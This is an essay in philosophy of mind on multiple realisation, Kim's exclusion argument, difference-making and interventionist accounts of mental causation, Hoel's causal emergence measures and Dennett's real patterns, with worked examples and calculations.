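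Physicists already accept identities of this restricted kind. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but the radiation that fills empty space also has a temperature, even though it contains no molecules.

Ned Block objected that Lewis's view does not tell us what a dog's pain and a person's pain have in common that makes them both pains. Lewis can answer that they fill the same role. Putnam identified pain with a functional state, which is defined by that role, while Lewis identified it with the state of the nervous system that fills the role. They may agree on everything else about the dog, and its pain is no less real on either view. It matters more whether creatures that share only the role have enough in common for a science to study them together.

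### Whether pain is like jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepted multiple realisation but argued that it leads to the opposite of Fodor's conclusion. His example was jade, a word that covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, which people once took for one. If geologists examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then learned from their records that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the colour of nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, meaning that the observed pieces don't support extending the claim to all jade.

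Kim asked why pain should be any different. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If Martians have a quite different mechanism for pain, the human evidence gives us little reason to expect that they would react the same way. The generalisation holds for humans because of how human brains are wired.

One could object that any kind can be split in this way. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet geologists still generalise about emeralds. Kim answered that joining two things with "or" causes trouble only when they are unlike, and supporters of multiple realisation insist that the realisers of pain are very unlike.

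Kim also argued that if a brain state realises a particular pain, the pain has exactly the same causal powers as that brain state. Scientists group things by their causal powers, so if the brain states that realise pain differ in those powers, scientists should put the pains into different groups too. He concluded that there could be a science of human pain and another of octopus pain, each reducible to the biology of its species, but no general science of pain. Kim wrote that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science".

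Kim stressed that pains would still exist on this view, just as pieces of jade do, unlike phlogiston. He thought only that the general concept of pain might not correspond to a single property in nature. By the tests in the first section, the man with toothache is in a state that exists, has effects and does not depend on anyone's judgement, even if it is a different kind of state from an octopus's pain.

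*Emergence Unscathed* rejects the inference that states with different physical realisers must belong to different scientific kinds. That inference does look too quick, because two states can differ in many of their effects and still share the ones a psychologist cares about, just as a cheque and a banknote burn differently but can both settle a bill.

Fodor answered Kim in 1997, and *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer 2009) quotes the main passages. Kim had argued that if pain occurs exactly when one of its realisers does, then pain and the list of realisers must be equally projectible. Fodor replied that confirmation depends on how we describe things as well as which things we describe. More importantly, he thought no argument about jade could show whether there are laws about pain. He wrote that "only God gets to decide" that, and that the special sciences provide evidence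 of reliable regularities that rest on very different mechanisms. He admitted that he had no idea why there should be any such regularities.

We therefore have to check whether the generalisation holds in another kind of creature. Ditz and Nieder (2015), in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items in the corvid songbird endbrain*, trained crows to judge how many items were on a display. Crows lack the layered cortex that monkeys have, and the two lineages separated about 300 million years ago. Yet the crows made the same pattern of errors as primates, in which larger numbers are harder to tell apart. The generalisation carried over from one sort of brain to another, whereas "jade is green" might not have carried over from one jade mineral to the other. But Ditz and Nieder also found that single neurons in crows respond to particular numbers much as they do in monkeys, so Kim could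 reply that the generalisation may have carried over because the realisers are alike after all.

Loewer has a different objection to Fodor. He agrees that nobody could do economics or psychology by tracking particles, and illustrates this with an example from Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. Kitcher argued that even if someone could trace the physics of every conception, the result would look like a gigantic coincidence, whereas R. A. Fisher explained it by natural selection. But Loewer thinks Fodor wanted more than useful explanations. He thinks Fodor wanted psychological laws that do not depend on physics, as in a story Fodor used to tell in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and tells them to choose any physics that will carry them out. Loewer replies that if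 physics already fixes where every particle goes, there is nothing left for such laws to determine.

On the milder view that Loewer describes, physical facts and laws also determine which psychological generalisations are laws. This view seems more credible than Fodor's, since it keeps hunger as a kind worth studying without adding anything to the world beyond what physics fixes. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, likewise holds that a science can be more or less independent of physics.

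### What counts as a different realisation

Both Fodor and Kim assumed that the same mental state has very different realisers. Bechtel and Mundale (1999) disputed this in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*. They argue that philosophers who say octopuses and people both get hungry use a loose notion of hunger, which ignores how differently the two look for food and eat it, but describe brains so finely that no two could match. By that standard, even one person's brain would not match itself from one day to the next. If we describe hunger and brain states in equal detail, we may find one type of each or, with finer descriptions, two of each.

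Bechtel and Mundale also argued that neuroscientists compare brain areas across species, partly by what the areas do, and that these comparisons would not work if brains had nothing in common. *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) challenges this part of their case.

Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, set conditions for a true case of multiple realization. Two creatures must be in states that psychology counts as the same kind and neuroscience counts as different kinds. The neural differences must be differences in how the states do the same psychological job, and they must not simply correspond to psychological differences, as they would if one creature remembered faces slightly better than the other. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one fail this test because both work in the same way, with metal rigid enough for the screw to pull the cork. A corkscrew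 and a device that pumps air under the cork pass because they remove the cork in different ways.

Many famous examples fail as well. In one experiment, surgeons redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets came to see with it. But the rewired area developed cells that responded to the angles of lines, as cells in ordinary visual cortex do, and the ferrets' sight was less sharp than normal. They seem to have grown a poorer version of the usual visual mechanism in a different part of the brain.

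In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, Rosenberg (2001) discusses a dilemma that Shapiro had posed earlier. If two realisers do the job in the same way, they are not really different realisations. If they do it in different ways, we should expect few laws that hold of both, apart from the trivial one that both do the job. This is a serious problem for Fodor, who needs very different realisers and interesting laws. The crows suggest that both are possible only if we count the layout of the brain as an important difference and the tuning of single cells as a detail.

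However, psychology may not need multiple realisation to justify it as a science. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, a blog post, Polger and Shapiro argue that even if minds were abstract computations that anything could run, that would not explain why there are sciences of weather and rocks. Whatever justifies geology could justify psychology too, even if every mental state had exactly one kind of realiser.

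### Twenty million stomach circuits

The best-known biological evidence comes from a circuit that moves part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Its cells fire in a fixed, repeating order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model of the circuit with three cells and seven connections. They varied the electrical properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20 per cent produced the right general rhythm. About 450,000, or 2.2 per cent, also matched measurements from real lobsters. Some of these had very different settings but nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

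The settings produce the rhythm, so differences between them affect what the circuit does, unlike the colour of a corkscrew. But it is doubtful whether they are differences in kind. Every version has the same three cells with the same connections, and a physiologist would probably call them all one circuit with different settings. The rhythm is also a physical type, a pattern of electrical activity, so an identity theorist could still identify something mental with it. The search shows that a nervous system can do the same thing with different fine-grained settings. It is not direct evidence about thoughts, since the circuit controls the pumping and filtering of food.

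The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes two possibilities. Different kinds of creature may realise the same mental state in different ways or, more radically, one brain may do so at different times. The second would be harder for Lewis, because restricting the identity between a mental state and a physical state to humans, or even to one woman, is not enough if the same belief is realised in her by one type of physical state in May and another in June.

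Neuroscientists have found changes of roughly this sort, which they call representational drift. Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, followed place cells, which fire when a mouse is in a particular place. Over 45 days, in an environment the mice knew well, the set of active place cells kept changing, and the sets from any two sessions overlapped by only 15 to 25 per cent. Schoonover and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded responses to smells for weeks. A program trained on the first day's cell activity to tell the smells apart did little better than chance after 32 days. Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, found that place cells still drifted when sights and smells were controlled with virtual reality, which suggests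 that drift isn't just due to differences in the mice's behaviour or slight changes in their surroundings.

Knowing a place is therefore not identical with activity in one fixed set of cells, but few identity theorists need to claim that it is. In the place-cell study, the cells that appeared in both sessions kept their preferred places, and there were enough of them to work out where the mouse was. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, found that single cells changed their responses to a film while the relations between the activity patterns for different parts of the film stayed stable. These relations are also physical and could be what realises the percept.

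The studies also do not show whether the mental state stayed the same. The researchers kept the smells constant, but a mouse may not have experienced them in the same way a month later. Perception may also not depend on the cells that drifted, and Schoonover and colleagues wondered what their results meant for the role of this area in smell. In the infant mice described earlier, the labelled cells could still bring back a memory weeks later, so the original cells do not always lose their role in a memory.

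Kim considered whether realisers might change within one person. He thought each mental state would still be reducible to that person's biology at that time, but that the reductions might become too narrow to be worth looking for. So far, drift does not seem to make them that narrow, because researchers keep finding patterns that persist as the cells change.

### Whether multiple realisation leads to dualism

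Shenker (2024), in *Modelling Thought Versus Modelling the Brain*, argues that nobody can accept multiple realisation and remain a physicalist. Suppose that three unlike physical states, P1, P2 and P3, all realise one mental kind, and that P4 realises another. Why doesn't P4 belong with the first three? Supervenience gives no answer, because if P4 did belong with them, there would still be no mental difference without a physical one. Shenker considers four explanations:

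1. P1, P2 and P3 share a physical feature that P4 lacks. Then the mental kind is that feature, and the identity theory is true.
2. An observer or device outside them reacts to all three in the same way. Two different laptops can run one program in this sense, because engineers built them for the same users. But nobody stands outside my brain and uses it, and if somebody did, we would have to ask what fixes the state of that user, and so on without end.
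3. P1, P2 and P3 play the same functional role. Shenker thinks this only moves the problem, because something must make three different processes count as one function, and it will be either a shared physical feature or somebody's interests.
4. It is a brute fact that they belong together. Then there are facts that physics does not fix, which is dualism.

The third explanation is the weak point. A landslide, a glacier and a pile of logs left by beavers can each dam a river. They are made of different things, but each holds back the water whether or not anyone is interested. Shenker could call holding back water a shared physical feature and treat dams under the first explanation. A functionalist could then treat pain the same way, as a state that injury causes and that makes an animal pull away. That would make functionalism a form of physicalism, and Fodor could still say that the realisers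 are unlike in every way that matters to a neuroscientist. If Shenker instead denies that holding back water is a physical feature, there is still no brute fact, because someone who knew what the rocks were doing to the water would need no further information to know that there was a dam.

Shenker's argument works better against the view that thinking is purely computation. Suppose an electronic component has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does, and its physics does not favour either description. If a brain also performs many computations at once, something has to determine which one is the thought. Shenker argues that neither evolution nor the environment can do this, because a brain interacts with countless physical quantities around it and we would first have to choose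 among them. She concludes that a computer can model thought only as it models a hurricane or digestion, by modelling the physical process.

Functionalists can avoid much of this by defining mental states through causes and effects in the body and its surroundings, as Lewis did. Whether a hand is burnt doesn't depend on how we label the voltages. This answer works for hunger insofar as hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, but it is less convincing for how hunger feels. Suppose an octopus and a woman feel the same pang, and their brain states share nothing except their role. The shared role explains why both states produce the pang only if having the pang is just being in a state with that role. Anyone who thinks the pang is something more, and can't find a physical feature that the two states share, is left with Shenker's brute fact.

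## Whether thoughts cause anything that brain processes do not

People who accept multiple realisation usually want to say that a thought depends entirely on the brain, is not a type of brain state, and still makes things happen. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, calls something emergent in this sense when it depends on matter at every moment but is distinct from that matter and has distinctive effects. These effects are hard to account for, because if nerve cells are already enough to raise a woman's arm, her intention seems to have nothing left to do. An intention that did nothing might still exist, but it would fail one of the most common tests for being real.

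### One raised hand

A woman steps to the kerb and puts up her hand to hail a taxi. Four claims about her look plausible, and according to Kim's exclusion argument they cannot all be true:

1. Her intention to hail the taxi caused her hand to go up.
2. Her intention is distinct from every physical state of her brain.
3. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
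4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes the event at that time, unless the event is overdetermined.

When someone raises her hand, the movement is a physical event. If it had a cause, something physical was enough to cause it, presumably a pattern of firing neurons that sent signals down her spinal cord to the muscles of her arm. If her intention is distinct from that pattern, the movement already had a complete cause without the intention, so the intention did not cause it.

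An event is overdetermined when it has separate causes, each sufficient alone to produce it. In Moore's example in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, Sally and Ted throw rocks that smash a window at the same moment. The woman's intention and N1 differ from the two rocks because the intention depends on N1. It would also be a strange coincidence if every deliberate movement had two independent causes.

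The claim about sufficient physical causes is known as causal closure. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, points out that closure allows for immaterial souls that never move matter, and for physical events that have no cause at all. But it rules out Descartes's view that an immaterial mind moves the body. Moore reports that philosophers usually defend closure by citing conservation laws in physics and the successes of neuroscience.

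Some philosophers concede that thoughts don't move hands but hold that they still cause other thoughts. Kim argues that this doesn't help. Suppose the woman's intention makes her worry that she has no cash. The worry depends on some brain state, so the intention can produce the worry only by producing that brain state, just as getting rid of a headache requires changing something in the brain. But the brain state is physical, so it already has a sufficient physical cause. On Kim's view, one process runs from brain state to brain state. The intention and the worry accompany that process, but the intention doesn't cause the worry, just as one shadow of a moving car doesn't cause the next.

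Kim thinks that a great deal depends on thoughts having effects, and Fodor said that it would be "the end of the world" if they had none. We see a taxi because the taxi causes us to have an experience, and we reason by letting old beliefs cause new ones. If thoughts had no effects, nobody would ever have worked anything out or done anything on purpose.

The claim that a sufficient cause excludes other causes is the easiest to attack. Kim once called it virtually an analytic truth, meaning roughly that it is true by definition. In *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Morris repeats a counterexample from Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane. When a hammer rests on soft clay, the hammer and its head both cause the dent. They are distinct causes, but unlike two rocks hitting a window. Karen Bennett similarly argues that an intention and the brain state it depends on are too closely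 connected to compete as causes.

Morris thinks the argument is stronger as an appeal to simplicity. If N1 is enough to explain the movement, we have no reason to add an irreducible mental cause. Read this way, the argument is not a proof, and a nonreductive physicalist can answer that the intention is nothing over and above N1, so it isn't an added cause. But we can then fairly ask what the intention does that N1 doesn't.

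### Kim's way out

Kim accepts closure and the exclusion principle, and argues that the intention still has effects because it is not distinct from the brain state. His method, functional reduction, starts like Lewis's argument about pain, with a causal role and the physical state that fills it. Intending to hail a taxi might consist in being in a state that is caused by wanting a taxi and seeing one approach, and that makes one's arm go up. In this woman, on this occasion, N1 fills that role. Kim (2002), in *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, also asks for an explanation of how the state fills the role, for example by tracing the signals from N1 to the muscles.

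There is then no further event of intending besides N1. Her intention caused whatever N1 caused, including the movement of her hand.

This allows one woman's intention to have effects on one occasion, but it doesn't settle the status of the general property of intending to hail a taxi, which she shares with thousands of people whose brains differ from hers. Kim offers two answers. The first is that there is no such property, only a common way of describing many different brain states. Kim calls this "an irrealist, a sort of eliminativist, option". The second is that the property is a very long list of brain states joined by "or". The property would then exist, but it would be as poor a basis for generalisation as jade.

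Moore quotes earlier passages in which Kim worried about the implications of reduced mental causation. Kim wrote in one that it looks like "a form of mental irrealism", and in another that it "all but banishes the very mentality it was out to save".

The worry is only partly justified. As with pain, the doubt is only about intention as a general kind. This woman still had an intention, and it caused her hand to rise. But we ordinarily think that two people who hail taxis raise their hands for the same reason. On Kim's view, each person's hand went up because of the particular kind of brain state that person was in, and the two states may have little in common.

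Kim thought that functional reduction works for beliefs, desires and intentions but not for how experiences feel, because he did not believe that a feeling can be defined by its causal role. He concluded that we may have to accept that these feelings have no effects. On that view, a man with toothache goes to the dentist because of what is happening in his brain, and how much the tooth hurts has no effect on whether he goes.

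### What makes the difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, accept that N1 was sufficient for the woman's hand to go up, but deny that N1 was therefore the cause. When a man takes a contraceptive pill, he does something that is sufficient for not getting pregnant, yet the pill isn't why he doesn't get pregnant. It makes no difference. List and Menzies propose that a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, and they define this with two conditions. F makes a difference to G if and only if:

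- in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present (the presence condition);
- in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent (the absence condition).

They illustrate this with Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Sophie pecks at a crimson target. She would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so the target's being crimson fails the absence condition. Its being red meets both conditions, so she pecked because it was red.

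Now suppose that a slightly different pattern of firing, N2, would also have realised the woman's intention and would also have sent her hand up. Suppose too that N1 makes her fingers tremble as she waves, and N2 would not have done so. There are then three situations to compare:

| Situation | Intention | N1 | Hand goes up | Fingers tremble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | yes |
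| N2 occurs instead of N1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| She has no intention to hail a taxi | no | no | no | no |

Her hand goes up in exactly the situations where she has the intention. It also goes up when N2 occurs without N1. So the intention made the difference to her hand going up and N1 did not, even though N1 was sufficient. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one. But N1 made the difference to her trembling, which occurs in exactly the situations where N1 does. The intention fails the presence condition for trembling because she could have had the intention without trembling.

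On this account, an intention, rather than the brain state that realises it, causes an effect when the effect would still have happened if the brain had realised the same intention slightly differently. To tell whether a thought or a brain state caused something, we therefore have to find out what would have happened if the brain state had been slightly different. Thinking about what "cause" means isn't enough.

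Kim would reply that he meant a different kind of causation, in which one event produces another. In that sense N1 surely caused her hand to rise, because it sent the signals to the muscles. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is, and Morris reports Barry Loewer's doubts about whether it has a place in physics. Perhaps Kim and his critics are both right about the woman. The signals came from N1, but keeping her hand down would have required changing her intention, because preventing N1 would only have led to N2.

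List and Menzies also have to weaken closure. They can say that a physical condition was sufficient for her hand to go up, but not that her hand going up had a physical cause in their sense. Weslake objects in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* that the evidence for closure seems to support the stronger claim that every event with a cause has a physical cause.

List and Menzies draw on an experiment with monkeys by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech. The researchers recorded from single neurons in a part of the parietal cortex involved in reaching. Their program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Weslake explains that the monkeys' intentions correlated with the overall firing rates. Given those rates, the rates of particular neurons provided no further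 information about what the monkey intended. Many detailed firing patterns therefore seem to correspond to the same intention, as N1 and N2 do in the example. Philosophers idealise the case by supposing that the monkey reaches when and only when the overall pattern occurs.

However, an overall firing rate is also a property of the brain. An identity theorist could say that the monkey's intention is this overall rate, and that the rate, rather than any more detailed pattern of firing, caused the monkey to reach. List and Menzies give a good reason to look for causes at the right level of detail, but that level could still be physical.

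### Which situations count

The definition of difference-making depends on which situations are relevantly similar, and Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, argues that this causes two problems. Suppose scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box, draw the crimson one at random, and show it to Sophie. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Its being crimson therefore meets the absence condition and counts as a cause, although she is still responding to red. Similarly, if the woman's brain happened to be such that without N1 she would have had no intention at all, N1 would count as a cause of her hand going up. It seems wrong that this should depend on what her brain would have done instead. Weslake similarly argues that we can judge that Sophie pecked because the target was red without knowing what colour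 it would otherwise have been, which Yablo's story doesn't mention.

The other problem is how far the relevant situations extend. Compare the woman's intention to hail a taxi with the less specific intention to wave, whether at a taxi or anything else:

- If we consider only situations almost exactly like the actual one, she hails a taxi whenever she intends to wave, so both intentions count as causes.
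- If we also include situations where she waves to a friend across the street, only the intention to hail a taxi counts.
- If we go further and include situations where she means to hail a taxi but gets distracted, neither counts.

List and Menzies do not say how near a possibility must be to count, and Jäger thinks ordinary language doesn't settle it either. Suppose Anna bets Beth a dollar that the light would come on if Anna flicked the switch. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth owes her the dollar even if the wiring was loose and the light might easily have stayed off. People seem to judge such "if" statements only by what happened, whereas List and Menzies need nearby possibilities to count as well.

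Jäger's own account replaces both conditions. A cause must be required, meaning that if it had been absent but something less specific had remained, the effect would not have happened. If the target had not been crimson but had still been red, Sophie would still have pecked, so its being crimson wasn't required. A cause must also be enough, meaning that nothing more specific was required. The target's being coloured wasn't enough, because Sophie needed it to be red. On this account, N1 was not required for the woman's hand to go up, because without N1 she could still have had the intention and raised her hand. But two causes at different levels can never share an effect, so Jäger keeps an exclusion principle much like Kim's and uses it to exclude N1.

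This account works only if we ignore artificial properties, such as the single property of being either red or wormy (having a worm attached). If the target had been red-or-wormy without being red, it would have had a worm, and Sophie would have pecked at that, so the target would not have needed to be red. Intentions must not be artificial in this way, and Jäger says that mental properties seem more natural than the countless detailed brain states that could realise them. Kim doubted this, which is why he compared pain to jade.

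Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, thinks that some difference-making account probably answers the exclusion argument, but she raises another problem. Functionalists define an intention partly by its typical effects. If intending to raise a hand is being in a state that typically makes the hand go up, then saying that the intention made the hand go up is not very informative. Molière mocked doctors for a similar explanation, that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

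Beebee gives the example of her cat, Fang, standing on the "k" key of her computer. She defines a letter-maker as something in a state that typically makes letters appear on her screen and is typically caused by her presence at the computer. Fang is therefore a letter-maker, and if he had not been one, no "k" would have appeared. But the "k" appeared because his paw was on the key, and adding his being a letter-maker as a further cause would be double-counting.

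Beebee concludes that functional properties do no causal work, and argues that this is easier to accept than most philosophers suppose. The event that was the woman's intention could still have caused her hand to go up. Knowing that it was an intention to hail a taxi would still be useful, because it tells us that she wasn't stretching or greeting a friend, and that she will probably get in if a taxi stops. "She intended to hail a taxi" is much more informative than "opium has a dormitive virtue", because people define intentions by many causes and effects, not only by the one they are trying to explain.

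### Changing a thought without changing the brain

To find out whether one thing causes another, scientists often change the first and see what happens to the second. James Woodward and other interventionists base a theory of causation on this practice. Roughly, C causes E if an intervention on C could change E. The intervention must affect E only through C. If doctors gave patients a new drug and a better diet together, the patients' recovery would not show that the drug worked.

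Many philosophers hoped that this theory would save mental causation. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, build what they consider the strongest argument that it doesn't. In outline:

1. Suppose that an intention, M, causes a movement, E. Then there is some possible intervention on M that changes E.
2. M supervenes on a brain state, P, so any intervention that changes M also changes P.
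3. P is a cause of E too, because changing P in the same way would also change E.
4. P does not affect E by way of M, since M depends on P without being an effect of P.
5. So the intervention also changes E by a route that bypasses M, like the better diet, which means that it was not a proper intervention on M.

So M does not cause E, and the same reasoning applies to every other thought and effect. The argument assumes only that thoughts are distinct from brain states and supervene on them, so it also applies to dualists who accept supervenience. It does not assume closure or that overdetermination is rare.

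Woodward suggested relaxing the rule so that an intervention on a thought may also change the brain state that the thought depends on. Michael Baumgartner objected that we could then never tell whether the thought, the brain state or both produced the effect.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest relaxing supervenience instead. Their example has two possible thoughts and four possible brain states. The probability of having the first thought is 0.75 in the first brain state, 0.5 in the second, 0.25 in the third and 0 in the fourth. In the first three brain states a person could have either thought, so an intervention could change the thought without changing the brain state. Such an intervention could be a proper one, and the argument then fails.

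If a change of thought can move a hand while the brain stays the same, closure is false. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this, and say that anyone who wants to keep closure can hold that thoughts cause only other thoughts. The proposal also allows two physically identical people to think different things, which most physicalists would regard as giving up physicalism. Gebharter and Sekatskaya reply that philosophers also used to think that causes must guarantee their effects, and many now accept causes that only make their effects probable. But they offer the proposal as a conceptual possibility and don't claim that anyone has found two different thoughts that go with the same fully described brain state.

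It seems more likely that the argument demands too much of an intervention. No government can raise the price of bread without changing what people do in shops, so by the same reasoning the price of bread could never cause a riot. Kim's argument similarly extends beyond thoughts. Nerve cells depend on molecules, so something smaller would cause the effects attributed to N1, unless N1 is identical with some arrangement of molecules.

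### Measuring causes at different scales

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to settle such questions by calculation. He argues that a large-scale description of a system can contain more information about its causes than a complete description of its smallest parts, and calls this causal emergence (Hoel 2016). His measure, effective information, is how much we learn about the system's next state from knowing its current one, when we set the system to each of its possible states equally often. This is the mutual information between cause and effect, measured in bits. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

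Take a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. From D it always stays in D. We set each state with probability 1/4:

- The next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so before we know which state was set, our uncertainty about it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
- If we set A, B or C, three next states remain possible, and our uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If we set D, there is none. On average this is 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits.
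- The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.189 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We now merge A, B and C into one state, X. The system always stays in whichever state it starts in, X or D. We set each with probability 1/2, so the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit before we know which state was set and zero afterwards. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than for the full description. In the blog post *now published my new theory of emergence*, Hoel compares this to the error correction that lets a phone recover a clear signal from a noisy one. The random movement among A, B and C is like noise, and merging them removes it. If N1 and N2 were like A and B, the woman's intention would be like X.

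In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Eberhardt and Lee argue that such a map can distort the system it describes. One objection is that setting a merged state is ambiguous, since someone could set X by setting A, B or C. Here the choice makes no difference, because all three lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. But Hoel's method can also merge states that behave differently, and then the result of setting X depends on which one we choose. They also show that if we simplify a model by both leaving out a variable and merging states, the result can depend on which we do first.

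A further weakness of the four-state example is that the whole gain comes from setting D more often, not from merging the states. We set D a quarter of the time in the full description but half the time after merging. If we keep setting D a quarter of the time after merging, the result is 0.81 bits again. If we instead set D half the time in the full description, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the result is 1 bit without any merging.

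Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the older theory relied too heavily on setting all states equally often. The older theory also selected one scale as best, which could exclude the small scale altogether. The new theory scores a description by how reliably each cause leads to a particular effect and how far each effect points back to a particular cause. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. In the four-state system, the full description scores about 0.41 and the merged one scores 1. If we set D a quarter of the time in both, the merged description still scores 0.81, so the gain no longer depends entirely on how often we set each state.

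It is less clear that this gain is extra causation. With D set a quarter of the time, the cause carries 0.81 bits of information about its effect in both descriptions. The merged description scores higher because the new measure divides this amount by the most that each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. So the merged description is more efficient, but it doesn't reveal an influence that the full description leaves out. Hoel would answer that a causal relation is stronger when there is less uncertainty about what leads to what.

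In the new theory, larger scales add to the smallest scale's contribution rather than replace it. In one eight-state example, the full description scores 0.66 and merging states adds 0.33. If brains worked like this, N1 and the woman's intention would both help cause her hand to go up. But larger scales add nothing when every small-scale state leads with certainty to its own distinct next state. If fundamental physics worked that way, the uncertainty Hoel relies on would exist only in our incomplete models. Hoel replies that a model with no uncertainty would have to cover the entire universe, and that nobody could intervene on the universe from outside.

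Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, read the older theory as denying scientific reductionism and criticised it in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. At least in the 2025 version, Hoel says explicitly that a large-scale description can score higher even when the small-scale facts determine everything about it. This is compatible with physicalism, but it means a high score for thoughts would not show that they add anything to what neurons do.

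*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) extends these ideas with a way to separate what each cause contributes alone from what several causes contribute only in combination. For example, if a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on unless we also know the position of the other. The method still sets all states equally often, so the doubt about that choice remains.

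Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence more broadly, as an improvement in a chosen property when we describe a system more coarsely in some permitted way. Merging parts of a system does not always improve the property. When they reduced two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each, three measures of connectivity rose for one network and fell for the other. They say that whether a system shows emergence depends on the property and the way of merging that an observer chooses. Given those choices, the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. But this leaves open why a particular property, such as effective information, should decide whether an intention is a cause.

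Nobody has yet shown with these measures that a human thought causes anything that its neural realisation does not. Hoel's 2025 paper demonstrates the new theory on small simulated systems and mentions that other researchers have measured causal emergence in brain scans. But a group of similar brain states in a scan can't be identified as a thought without other evidence that the person is thinking it.

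The monkey experiment has the same difficulty. The researchers inferred what a monkey intended from where it reached. If we count a brain state as an intention to reach for a target only because it leads the monkey to reach there, the intention is bound to go with the reaching, whatever the neurons do. To test whether an intention makes a difference that its neural realisation does not, experimenters would need to vary the detailed firing pattern and confirm that the intention had stayed the same, without relying on the movement that the intention is supposed to explain.

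## Whether a thought is real because it is a useful pattern

It may be impossible to detect a monkey's intention separately from its movements, because an intention may just be a pattern in what an animal does and would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this view of beliefs, desires and intentions, but still thought they were real.

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Some critics objected that centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others that they are obviously real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied with the example of his lost sock centre, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as abstract and well defined as a centre of gravity, but useless. Dennett thought that people who ask whether beliefs are real mostly want to know whether beliefs are good abstractions or useless ones. To make that distinction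 precise, he needed a test for when a pattern is real.

### Nine hundred dots

In one example, a program prints 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so five black bars appear. The program also adds noise by printing some randomly chosen dots in the wrong colour.

To send the picture to a friend, we could list every dot in order, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. This works for any picture, however disorderly. If only a few dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and then the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list. He based this test on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, by which a series is random if nothing shorter than the series will reproduce it.

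Dennett does not calculate the lengths, but information theory sets a lower limit. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the exceptions take on average at least

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

| Dots in the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before adding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The sender must also include the rule for the bars, but the rule is short, so the pattern is still real at 25 per cent noise. At 50 per cent the pattern is gone, because each dot is as likely to be black as white and including the rule only adds bits to the message.

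Even at 25 per cent, the saving requires a good code. A plain list of the wrong dots' positions needs about ten bits per dot, so 225 wrong dots take roughly 2,250 bits, far more than listing the whole picture. The pattern is real because a better code exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", as Dennett says. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would notice the bars, but the short description would still be possible.

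Naming the picture "F" and sending that single letter would work only if the friend had a list of pictures and their names. A list that named every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

### A world with one rule

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time passes in ticks. What a cell does next depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

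- if exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is;
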